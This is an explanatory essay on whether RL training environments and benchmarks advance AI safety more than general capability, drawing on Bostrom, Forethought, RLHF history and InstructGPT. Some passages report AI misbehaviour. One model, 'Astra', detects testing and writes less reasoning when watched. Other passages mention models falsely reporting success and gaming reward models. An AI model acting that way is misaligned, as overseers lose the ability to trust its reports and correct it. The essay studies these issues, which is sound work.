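# Training infrastructure that advances both AI safety and general AI capability: claims of differential progress and how to judge them

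## Training infrastructure and the idea of differential progress

Training infrastructure is the reusable material and software that developers use to train AI models: sets of tasks, programs that score attempts at them, datasets, and the software that runs the training. Developers of language models use it mostly to teach commercially valuable skills such as programming. It can also teach skills that help people reduce risks from AI or other technology, such as finding security flaws in order to fix them or researching how models work internally. Some developers, founders and researchers argue that infrastructure chosen for such skills brings about differential progress, meaning a larger improvement in safety than general gains in capability would have brought by default. Critics answer that most such claims are unproven, or that they describe ordinary capability work under another name.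 The dispute is partly about how the training works and partly about an idea, older than language models, about the order in which technologies are invented.

### How a task trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results. Suppose the task is to add an export function to a calendar program. The model receives a prompt, which is the written request, and a workspace, which is an isolated copy of the program's files where it can read and edit code and run commands. It works until it ends the attempt or reaches a limit. A grader, here a set of automatic tests hidden from the model, then runs on the resulting files and returns a score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe the same parts for other kinds of work, such as building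 pivot tables in a cloned spreadsheet program or finding the cheapest flat on a copy of a holiday-rental site. A training environment is a set of tasks with its workspace and grader, though people in the field use the word "environment" loosely.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) explains how attempts are scored in a training run on 1,700 programming tasks. An attempt earns the fraction of the requested checks that it passes, so passing 3 out of 12 gives 0.25. If the task changes an existing program, further tests cover what the program could already do, and failing any of them cuts the score to zero, even if the attempt passes all the requested checks.

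The model tries each task eight times. The training software subtracts the average of the eight scores from each one, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. Suppose the scores are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so the best attempt gets +2, the second +1, the next three 0 and the last three −1. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make what it wrote in attempts above zero more likely and what it wrote in attempts below zero less likely. Mehta and colleagues ran 108 rounds of this, with 128 attempts in each.

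Training uses only the differences between scores in a group, so eight equal scores provide no signal. If grading is pass-or-fail and the model solves a task one time in twenty, 66% of groups of eight will be all failures or all successes. Partial credit would give many of these groups differing scores. The same arithmetic explains why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time.

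### Evaluations and environments

Without the weight update, this procedure is an evaluation, or benchmark. It uses the same prompt, workspace and grader, but the score is recorded rather than used for training. SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming ability, gives a model a real code repository and runs tests on the result. Mehta and colleagues' repository tasks have the same format. According to Barber and Denain, laboratories use environments for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, and to collect successful attempts that a model can then imitate. An employee of one start-up reported 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarking.

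Benchmarks and training environments differ in some ways. A benchmark is still informative when every model scores zero on it, but models can't learn from the same tasks until they begin to solve a few. A benchmark also loses much of its value as a measurement once developers train on it. Still, building a benchmark takes largely the same work as building a training environment, so publishing a well-graded test of a skill comes close to publishing a way to train models in that skill.

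Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents this as an opportunity. It argues that metrics speed up progress on the tasks they measure, chiefly because they allow rapid automated learning, so people who want AI to help with a task such as negotiation should invest in ways to grade it. The same mechanism applies to dangerous skills. A graded test of whether a model can break into a network, built so that its developer can spot the danger early, also contains the parts needed to train a model to do so.

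### Transfer

People who build training environments choose the tasks but have much less control over what the model learns from them. Improvement on tasks outside the training set is called transfer, and the evidence on how much to expect is uneven.

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large model with public weights, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On SWE-Bench Pro, which closely resembles the training tasks, its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete systems built over many hours and has no counterpart in the training data, it went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to solving 5. After comparing attempts from before and after training, they concluded that the model had mostly gained habits of finishing work, rather than knowledge of programming. These habits were implementing the whole specification, testing against the requirement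 instead of its own code, and keeping track of what must not break. All three researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training environments, and each figure for the trained model comes from a single run. The six benchmarks are also fairly close to the kind of work the model was trained on. An earlier result from the same group is more striking, if it holds up. Training a model on office work, without any software engineering, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

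Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found much less transfer. They trained small models in one of five simulated settings at a time and tested them in the other four. Training in a household simulator raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score there by 78.6 points, but raised its average score in the other settings by only 4.9. Transfer was negative in one case, where a somewhat larger model trained in a simple grid world fell from 28.6 to 10.3 on a shopping task. These models are much smaller and older than Kimi K2.7, and each simulator has its own set of permitted commands, which Xi and colleagues think accounts for part of the gap. By contrast, a model that has learned to work at a command line can use that skill in other command-line tasks.

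Subject matter is a poor guide to what will transfer. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a training run on general, non-code material that improved mathematics, physics and software engineering. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), transfer was uneven. Training on chat prompts with a reward model (a model that scores answers) improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did, while training with a grader that only checks for correctness improved answers to open-ended questions much less. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points to how much information the environment shows the model and how much planning it requires as predictors of transfer. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) likewise focuses on the pressures a task places on the model rather than its surface domain.

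This is why training infrastructure is dual-use, meaning it can serve both harmful and protective ends. An environment for repairing security flaws requires long, careful work in unfamiliar code. A model that gets better at that will probably get better at commercial programming too, and perhaps at attacking the same code. Both sides of the dispute need evidence of how much it improves, because the results above range from a decline to a large gain.

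### Skills and traits

Many disagreements about safety and capability come from confusing safety-relevant capabilities with safety properties. A safety-relevant capability is a model's skill that people can use to reduce risk, such as finding a flaw in a web server and writing the patch. A safety property is a trait of the model's behavior, whatever its skill, such as admitting that the patch failed its tests.

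Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connect the distinction between general capability and safety to the old one between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. They use truthfulness to show how easily one word can cover both capability and safety. It combines accuracy, which is a general capability, with calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. They advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

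Greater skill can make a model's traits better or worse. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of more capable language models, which are better at avoiding harmful answers and may also be better at deceiving people. So when a developer reports that an environment made a model good at interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, the report is evidence of a capability. A critic who replies that the model is no more honest than before may be right without refuting that report. Some cases are borderline between capability and trait. In Mehta and colleagues' run, the rule that one broken feature cancels the whole score trains something like care, but coding benchmarks can't show whether care with other people's code extends to restraint in other matters.

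### From Bostrom to AI

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) doubted that bans on dangerous technologies would work. He argued that a feasible technology that promises large profits is probably impossible to stop, and that for some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of a ban could be fatal to humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", or "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that protect against other ones. In biology, this meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons. He considered a development neutral from a security perspective if it helps attack and defence equally, unless it is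 made by countries that one trusts.

In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers and its own dangers would have to be faced sooner or later. The proposal therefore did not start out as a case for slower AI.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a tool for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*, and a peer-reviewed version followed as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They sort protective technologies into those that make a risky technology itself safer (safety technologies), those that reduce its harm without changing it (defensive technologies), and those that deliver the same benefit with less risk (substitutes). Sandberg, one of the group, gives examples in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*.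 Coded locks on nuclear weapons are a safety technology, seat belts and airbags are defensive technologies (a vaccine is perhaps a clearer case), and solar power is a substitute for fossil fuels. The approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and to be able to change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that both are sometimes possible.

AI does not fit Sandberg's conditions well. He writes that the approach works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, and that it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. Language models are highly general-purpose. Yet he also calls the application to AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) very clear, since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. The two judgements are compatible only if it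 is possible to speed up the safety method more than powerful AI, and it is an open question whether training infrastructure can do this.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) narrowed the idea to "differential AI development", which concerns the order in which different forms and uses of AI are developed. Forethought concedes that markets will eventually build most valuable applications, but argues that when AI is improving fast, even a small speed-up could make a risk-reducing capability arrive before the risk-generating one it counters. One of its main examples is automating safety research early relative to capability research. It recommends curated datasets and schemes for evaluating tasks, among other means, both of which are training infrastructure.

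### Slowing, speeding up and choosing a safer design

Someone who wants to change the order of events can also hold back the dangerous work. Forethought thinks this belongs in the portfolio but favours it less, partly because it creates conflict with everyone who wants the technology, and partly because it is hard to do locally, since another developer may take over a project that one gives up. The historical record is slightly more encouraging. Sandberg lists bans that largely held, including the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, and finds that bans tend to work where the necessary equipment is large and visible, where few people want the technology, or where a single body decides. The largest AI training runs do need large, visible equipment, but very many people want the technology.

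A single willing funder or laboratory can begin speeding up protective work without a wider consensus. Vitalik Buterin's def/acc programme leans towards this approach, and *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes it as a version of Bostrom's idea with more weight on accelerating defence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments could give projects on protective technologies preferential access to computing power. The weakness of this approach is that it does not slow the development of dangerous technologies, and may speed it up if the protective work spills over.

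Another option is to favour safer ways of building AI. Forethought's example is to prefer scaffolded agents, in which ordinary software organises the work of a language model, to agents trained end to end, because people can more easily see what scaffolded agents are doing. This preference is in tension with the enthusiasm for training environments. The same appendix suggests that reinforcement learning which selects for behaviour is more likely to give a model subversive goals than methods that put no direct selection pressure on its top-level planning. An environment could therefore bring forward a useful protective skill while entrenching a riskier kind of training. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes much further and proposes an international body that would develop safer architectures while restricting today's methods. It acknowledges that there is little evidence yet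 for such architectures, that they would reduce performance, and that the techniques, if released, might make the largest existing models considerably more capable.

### Capabilities externalities and the default

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety work. Bostrom had less need of the concept because a vaccine and a biological weapon are separate things, so one can fund the vaccine alone. A training environment, however, changes a single model, and training a protective skill may also improve general skills through transfer.

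Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that more capable models can help or harm safety, so a capability externality isn't bad by definition, but they don't count it as a safety gain either. They ask that safety research improve safety more than it would have improved by default. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability of an image classifier to flag inputs unlike any it has seen. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this without anyone working on it. A method therefore makes differential progress if it improves detection while accuracy stays the same, but not if it raises accuracy and detection only improves along the existing trend.

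A project could also have a large externality and still make differential progress if it improved safety by more than the added capability alone would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika think more cautious researchers should aim for almost no externality. This standard is hard for a training environment to meet, because the skills a model learns there usually carry over to other tasks.

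## Stating the claim: how infrastructure could help safety more than general capability

Few training environments leave general capability untouched, so a developer who builds one for the sake of safety has to argue that the benefit outweighs what comes with it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Usefulness: people can reduce a particular risk with the skill that the infrastructure teaches.
2. Speed: models acquire the skill sooner with the infrastructure than they would without it.
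3. Small spillover: the infrastructure adds little to general capability compared with what it adds to the skill.
4. Access: the people who would reduce the risk get to use the skill in time.

The argument fails if any premise is false, and different projects cast doubt on different premises. Safety researchers write a lot of code, so a training environment for ordinary programming is useful to them. But it does badly on speed, because developers already train language models to program, and on spillover, because programming is fairly central to general capability. An environment for negotiating treaties might do well on both but fail on access because diplomats won't use the result.

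Spillover also reaches other developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists training on the same environments or specialised datasets at lower cost as one way Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely, though this counts every method of following, including smuggled chips and stolen secrets. Whether copying is bad depends on what is copied. If an environment teaches models to report their own mistakes, its developer should be glad for rivals to have it.

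### Forethought's case for speeding up useful applications

Forethought made the fullest case for the claim in its March 2025 essay on AI tools for existential security. It starts from the premise that rapid AI progress is the greatest source of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and could also provide ways to deal with that risk. The essay groups the promising applications into three clusters.

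Epistemic applications help people anticipate problems and think clearly about them. AI forecasters with good track records could warn of new technologies, and could help rival parties agree on what to expect, if those parties trusted them. Other systems could check facts or rate how truthful AI systems are. Help with moral philosophy is also an epistemic application, since Forethought worries about moral errors that are both subtle and catastrophic.

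Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements that would benefit all of them. A negotiation tool could handle many parties at once and process confidential information without revealing it. AI arms inspectors could verify a treaty if both sides trusted them not to leak what they saw. Forethought worries most about this part of its proposal, because even tools that work as intended could do harm. Small cliques could use coordination tools to take power from everyone else, and tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

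Risk-targeted applications use AI against specific dangers. AI could help screen for pandemic pathogens, or secure computer systems so that powerful models are harder to steal and rogue models are less able to copy themselves out. The most ambitious application is automating safety research. Forethought suggests that if this came early enough, making AI systems behave as intended might change from a problem nobody could solve in time to one that could be solved with enough computing power.

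Some of these are much easier to train for than others. A trainer can check forecasts against events and use a negotiation simulator to score the deal each side gets, but there is no agreed grader for moral philosophy.

Forethought doesn't expect to bring a key application forward by decades, but AI is still attracting money and talent, which suggests that the market hasn't yet taken every opportunity. The possible speed-up may be a few weeks or months for obviously profitable or fashionable applications, and many months or even years for those that are less profitable or harder to imagine.

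The proposed ways to accelerate an AI application cover most of what goes into it, including data, grading schemes and the scaffolding built around a model. Someone who wants AI to help people avoid bad decisions could collect a dataset of known errors, and someone who wants to automate a research field could save its working notes and conversations for future training. Scaffolding may become obsolete with the next generation of models, but it can still be worth building if the boost comes at a critical time or helps produce better data.

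Two further means have little to do with building models. First, as AI systems take over more research, a company will be able to change its research priorities just by moving computing power, so Forethought wants people to persuade company leaders and governments in advance to use it for crucial applications. Second, some applications will be held up by slow adoption, and these will need a better interface, a trusted brand, an institution ready to use the tool, or a privacy system for cautious users.

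Forethought leaves out learning algorithms and, in most cases, model architectures, because they are too general to speed up one application more than others. By that standard, a set of graded negotiation tasks is specific enough to qualify, but the software that runs reinforcement learning over any set of tasks is about as general as a learning algorithm. A company that sells both therefore can't use arguments about the tasks to defend the software.

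Forethought says in a footnote that optimising for one task may improve others, that the ideal metric would cause less of this spillover, and that some spillover still leaves room for a differential benefit. These claims are reasonable, but they don't include a measurement of spillover. Forethought still makes a large recommendation, that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now and more than half might do so later.

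### Why not slow the dangerous applications instead?

Forethought argues that acceleration, besides avoiding conflict, has another advantage over delay. A technology arrives as soon as anyone makes the breakthrough, so a group can speed it up by building it but can delay it only by restraining everyone else.

Events in 2026 mostly support this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week of delay gives a company's rivals a chance to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. If companies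 agreed to slow down together, US antitrust law could treat the deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

But slowing down alone is possible. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. And if a developer needs nobody's consent to build an environment, there is a risk that it will underestimate the spillover and nobody will be in a position to stop it.

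The two approaches can also work together. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that governments define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but the proposal would make the spillover premise easier to satisfy, because the resources for protective work would come from the riskiest research instead of adding to the total.

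### Reversing the order of arrival

The four premises can support different accounts of how the infrastructure helps. In Forethought's main account, a protective capability overtakes the dangerous capability it is meant to counter.

Suppose that AI will be good enough to help design a dangerous virus in June, and that AI screening of DNA orders will be good enough to catch the attempt in September. A training environment brings screening forward by five months, to April, and its spillover brings virus design forward by one month, to May. Screening is now possible a month before the danger instead of three months after it. But if DNA manufacturers take two months to install the system, screening starts in June, a month after the danger begins.

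In symbols, let *g* be the original lag of the protective capability behind the dangerous one, *a* the acceleration of the protective capability, *s* the acceleration of the dangerous one through spillover, and *w* the wait before people put the protection to use. Protection comes first if

*a* − *s* > *g* + *w*.

Here 5 − 1 is greater than 3, so the order would reverse if installation were instant. With installation time included, 5 − 1 is less than 3 + 2, so the order stays the same. The acceleration still helps, because it shortens the exposure from five months to one.

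The inequality covers only one danger. A gain in general capability may also hasten cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems, and screening DNA orders does nothing about either. The route is therefore most convincing when the protective skill has little to do with core AI research. Forethought thinks automated negotiation is such a case, but automating research in one area may well help automate it in others.

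### Removing a bottleneck in safety work

A more modest version of the claim is that the infrastructure would remove a particular obstacle to safety research. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, says that about half the evaluations published with major models measure general capabilities and half measure dangerous ones. It wants people to add evaluations of beneficial skills, which could then become training environments. It contrasts getting better at Python, a general capability, with getting better at using TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, which removes a bottleneck specific to safety.

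BlueDot suggests two ways of finding such bottlenecks. One is to have a model reproduce a finished safety project, such as an analysis of a small language model, and to turn the steps where it gets stuck into graded tasks. The other is to ask safety researchers to spend a couple of weeks writing down every time an AI tool frustrates them or slows them down.

In the logs BlueDot imagines, one safety researcher complains that a model invents citations, another that no model can correctly trace signals through the residual stream, the channel that carries information between the layers of a language model, and a third that a model needs ten exchanges to understand how a codebase is organised. Only the tracing problem is particular to interpretability. Other scholars and programmers have the other two problems, so AI companies have good commercial reasons to fix them. Safety researchers' logs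 will contain real obstacles to safety work, but many of them will be obstacles to work of every kind, and building an environment that removes those is general capability work. One way to check is to ask whether a researcher trying to make models more powerful would want the same fix just as much.

The obstacle also has to be the one holding up the result. In BlueDot's breakdown of vaccine development, the slow step might be the literature review or the clinical trials. If it is the trials, a model that reviews the literature perfectly will save little time.

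### Making models honest enough for risky work

Sometimes a model already has a skill, but people can't rely on it. A model may be able to run a safety experiment and write it up, but if it sometimes reports success when the experiment failed, a researcher has to check everything. This unreliability probably matters more in safety research than in most capability research, because a higher score is easier to verify than an explanation of a model's behaviour.

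Honesty would also help the people who watch for deception. If models often misstate their results out of carelessness, an overseer can't treat each false report as a sign of deception. Every false report would be worth investigating if careless ones were rare.

On this route, the infrastructure teaches a trait, so the usefulness and speed premises have to be about behaviour rather than skill. Spillover also happens differently, because people will trust an honest model with more work, including work on building stronger models, even if it is no more capable than a dishonest one.

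It is also easy to mislabel accuracy training as honesty training. An environment that trains a model to look up facts before answering will reduce false statements, but mostly by making the model more accurate rather than more honest. An environment for honesty would instead reward the model for reporting when its search finds nothing.

### Having capable models to study

Some safety problems may appear only in more capable models. Rodriguez reports that researchers testing Astra found it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Researchers who only had weak models might never have seen either behaviour. Someone could therefore argue that safety research needs stronger models, and hence better infrastructure of every kind.

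Unlike the other routes, this one does not keep spillover into general capability small, because it is supposed to help safety through general capability. The benefit then has to come entirely from what researchers learn and from people acting on it. Astra is a discouraging example of this too. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and by Rodriguez's account, the company released it anyway.

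### Hendrycks and Mazeika's replies

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in 2022 against safety researchers advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. Their three arguments count more strongly against some routes than others.

They point out that advancing general capability is not neglected, while many important and tractable safety problems are. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to build more capable models in order to study them, because a few more people will hardly change when such models arrive but could have made a real difference elsewhere. But if a safety researcher's deliberate work on general capability would hardly speed up the field, then accidental spillover from a small, narrow environment may not matter much either. The reply is therefore a stronger argument that capability work wastes safety researchers' effort than that spillover is dangerous.

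Forethought also wants effort to go where the market underinvests, so the same reply works better as a test of the order and bottleneck routes than as an objection to them. A training environment for Python fails this test, while one for tracing signals inside a language model probably passes. One for honesty falls in between, because paying customers also want honesty but may care less about the failures that matter in safety research.

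Their second reply is that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build new capabilities and then use them. Like the first, this reply most weakens the case for building models to study. Astra's testers did not have to build Astra, and Rodriguez notes that researchers could go on studying today's models even if companies stopped building stronger ones. Outside researchers may lack access to a company's models, but they can ask for it without advancing capabilities. For the bottleneck route, waiting makes sense when the problem is one that somebody will fix anyway, such as invented citations, but much less sense when safety researchers need a tool that nobody else wants.

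The reply mostly fails against the order route, where the concern is that protection comes late if people wait for general progress to deliver it. Screening that relies on what others have already built may not be ready until after the danger has arrived.

The remaining reply, made by some research teams, is that they have the purest intentions and must therefore race ahead of less careful competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it highly doubtful that a team could reliably keep a large lead. Even if one could, they add, spending the same resources on safety research might reduce risk more.

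Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defends a subtler idea that he calls a "race to the top". He means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers spread them. He says explicitly that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, that this pushes competitors to go faster in both races, and that a company can set an example from second place.

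The reply about motives applies mainly to laboratories, and hardly at all to a charity that publishes a dataset for spotting errors in forecasts. A start-up that sells environments to the leading companies is harder to exempt, because it profits from their race even though it doesn't compete in it. Good intentions, where they exist, don't make any of the four premises true.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered the worry that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to deploy models earlier. They answered that many companies at the time had no credible safety effort to be falsely confident about, but that the field should guard against this later. This risk is greatest for the honesty route, because its purpose is to let people rely on models more.

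### A claim precise enough to be wrong

"Our environments accelerate AI safety" is compatible with almost any outcome. A testable version has to say which skill, compared with what, for whom and by when, and it has to put a limit on the spillover:

> By [date], [named users] will use a model trained with [this infrastructure] to do [a protective task] at [a stated level]. Without the infrastructure, they would reach that level [this much] later. The training will raise [a measure of general capability] by at most [an amount] more than [the alternative training] would.

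A start-up that builds interpretability environments might state its claim like this. By June 2027, at least five university groups will use a model trained in the environment to check small language models for hidden behaviours, and it will find 70% of the behaviours the start-up has planted. Without the environment, no model available to those groups would reach 70% before 2028. On a stated set of general benchmarks, the model will score at most one point higher than it would have after the same amount of training on ordinary programming tasks.

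This could turn out false in several ways. The model might find only half the planted behaviours. Another developer's next release, with no special training, might reach 70% by August 2027. The start-up's only customer might keep the trained model to itself, and the universities would get nothing. Or the groups might use the model, but real hidden behaviours might differ so much from the planted ones that even a perfect score reduces no risk.

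Almost any decent environment will look good if the trained model is compared with the same model before training. This includes the programming tasks on which Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code. Comparing the environment with an equal amount of ordinary training shows whether it favours the protective skill, but not how much general capability the project adds to the world, because the buyer might not have done the ordinary training. A developer who claims that the environment adds almost no general capability has to compare it with no extra training, and will find it much harder to stay within the one-point limit.

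## Comparing the claim with past cases: human feedback, step-by-step grading and interpretability

Safety researchers have previously built or inspired training infrastructure that others then used to make AI more capable. The best-known cases date from 2017 to 2023. They involve models far weaker than today's, but the work is old enough to trace its effects.

### Human feedback as a safety project

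In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, explains why he worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge a model's actions by their expected consequences, and to train the model towards actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in these problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start trying to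 solve them.

The first paper, in 2017, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger OpenAI team to try it on language models, which required building a lot of software for training them. The team finished its first language project in 2019 and refined the method in a follow-up until it seemed ready for production. Some team members, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, turned the method into a product.

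### How a reward model learns from rankings

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they made InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text that often failed to do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs.

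These rankings trained a reward model, in this case a smaller language model. If *r*₁ is its score for the preferred answer and *r*₂ its score for the other, training reduces the average of

−log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*).

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a contractor will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor did prefer the first and 1.31 if they preferred the second. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards the opposite order.

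InstructGPT then answered about 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's scores. The reward also included a penalty for differing too much from the model that had learned by imitation, since a model can otherwise learn to give answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Nobody had to label answers at this stage, so a company pays for the rankings once and can use the reward model on as many attempts as it likes.

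### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. The final training run for the large InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computation as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, investing more in alignment was a better use of money than training larger models.

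The small model had learned to give people the kind of answer they asked for, and this mattered more to them than the difference in size. It had not become more knowledgeable than the large model, and on a test of truthfulness it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

Safety also improved, but less consistently. When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and many more when told to be toxic. It was no less biased. The contractors who labelled the training data had put helpfulness to the user first, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. So the training mostly improved obedience,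 which helps safety only when the instructions are good.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer. Safety researchers worry that a company under competitive pressure may refuse to accept that loss. InstructGPT showed an alignment tax at first, scoring lower than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in more training on GPT-3's original training text, although reading comprehension and translation stayed somewhat worse.

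Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the alignment tax depended on model size. After RLHF, small models did much worse on a wide range of tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when they had to answer without examples and equally well with them. RLHF on ordinary conversations also made models already trained on code better at programming, presumably because they followed instructions better. They warned that alignment research on small models alone could give the wrong idea about large ones. A developer who measures the spillover from a training environment on a small model could make the same mistake.

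Bai and colleagues called the improvement an "alignment bonus" and saw little reason to deploy a model without such training. The improvement helps adoption, because companies will want to train their models this way. It is also a capabilities externality. In this case, training on conversations unrelated to code improved programming.

In the same study, little of the safety came from the infrastructure itself. Bai and colleagues collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For the second, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke, so a company with the same software but only the helpfulness data could have built a useful and fairly dangerous assistant.

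Later work used the method for both safety and general capability. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) took RLHF models trained only to be helpful and used AI feedback to train them to be harmless, which is the kind of follow-up that safety researchers had hoped for. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several simpler successors that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, including one that needs only a label for whether each answer is desirable. The original software was therefore partly replaceable within about two years, but developers continued to train models on human preferences.

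### Christiano's defence

Christiano argues that the early work on RLHF was worth doing because it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before the basic solution exists. If nobody has built RLHF, few people will take an interest in how it might fail, especially when models have plenty of more mundane faults. More ambitious proposals also need the same components. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, and training them still requires learning a reward from an expensive overseer. He doesn't think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and he wants further research on it to address important failures.

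Critics object that RLHF hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He added that somebody would have developed RLHF once it did matter. He expects safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress to be small by default, because they are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

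He also doubts that slower progress would have helped much. If people had underestimated AI for longer, he argues, investment would have come later but more abruptly. He would rather see the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He also thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. This argument is weaker for anyone who thinks institutions or slow theoretical research need the extra years.

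Other critics say that RLHF hides problems that developers would otherwise have to solve properly. Christiano thinks that without RLHF, developers would have hidden these problems with cruder methods. He takes more seriously the objection that this whole approach to alignment can't work. He disagrees with it, but accepts that if it were true, most of the benefits would disappear. The usefulness premise, one of the four, would then be false, and even a small spillover would be too much.

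In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

### How much of ChatGPT was due to RLHF?

Oliver Habryka replied under Christiano's post that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that the product's effect on AI capabilities was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a free assistant anyone could talk to, released when the public had not yet noticed how good language models were. He expected ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar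 effect.

Habryka then estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting large companies' internal spending, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to that. Overall, Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment was, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried that drawing in Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder.

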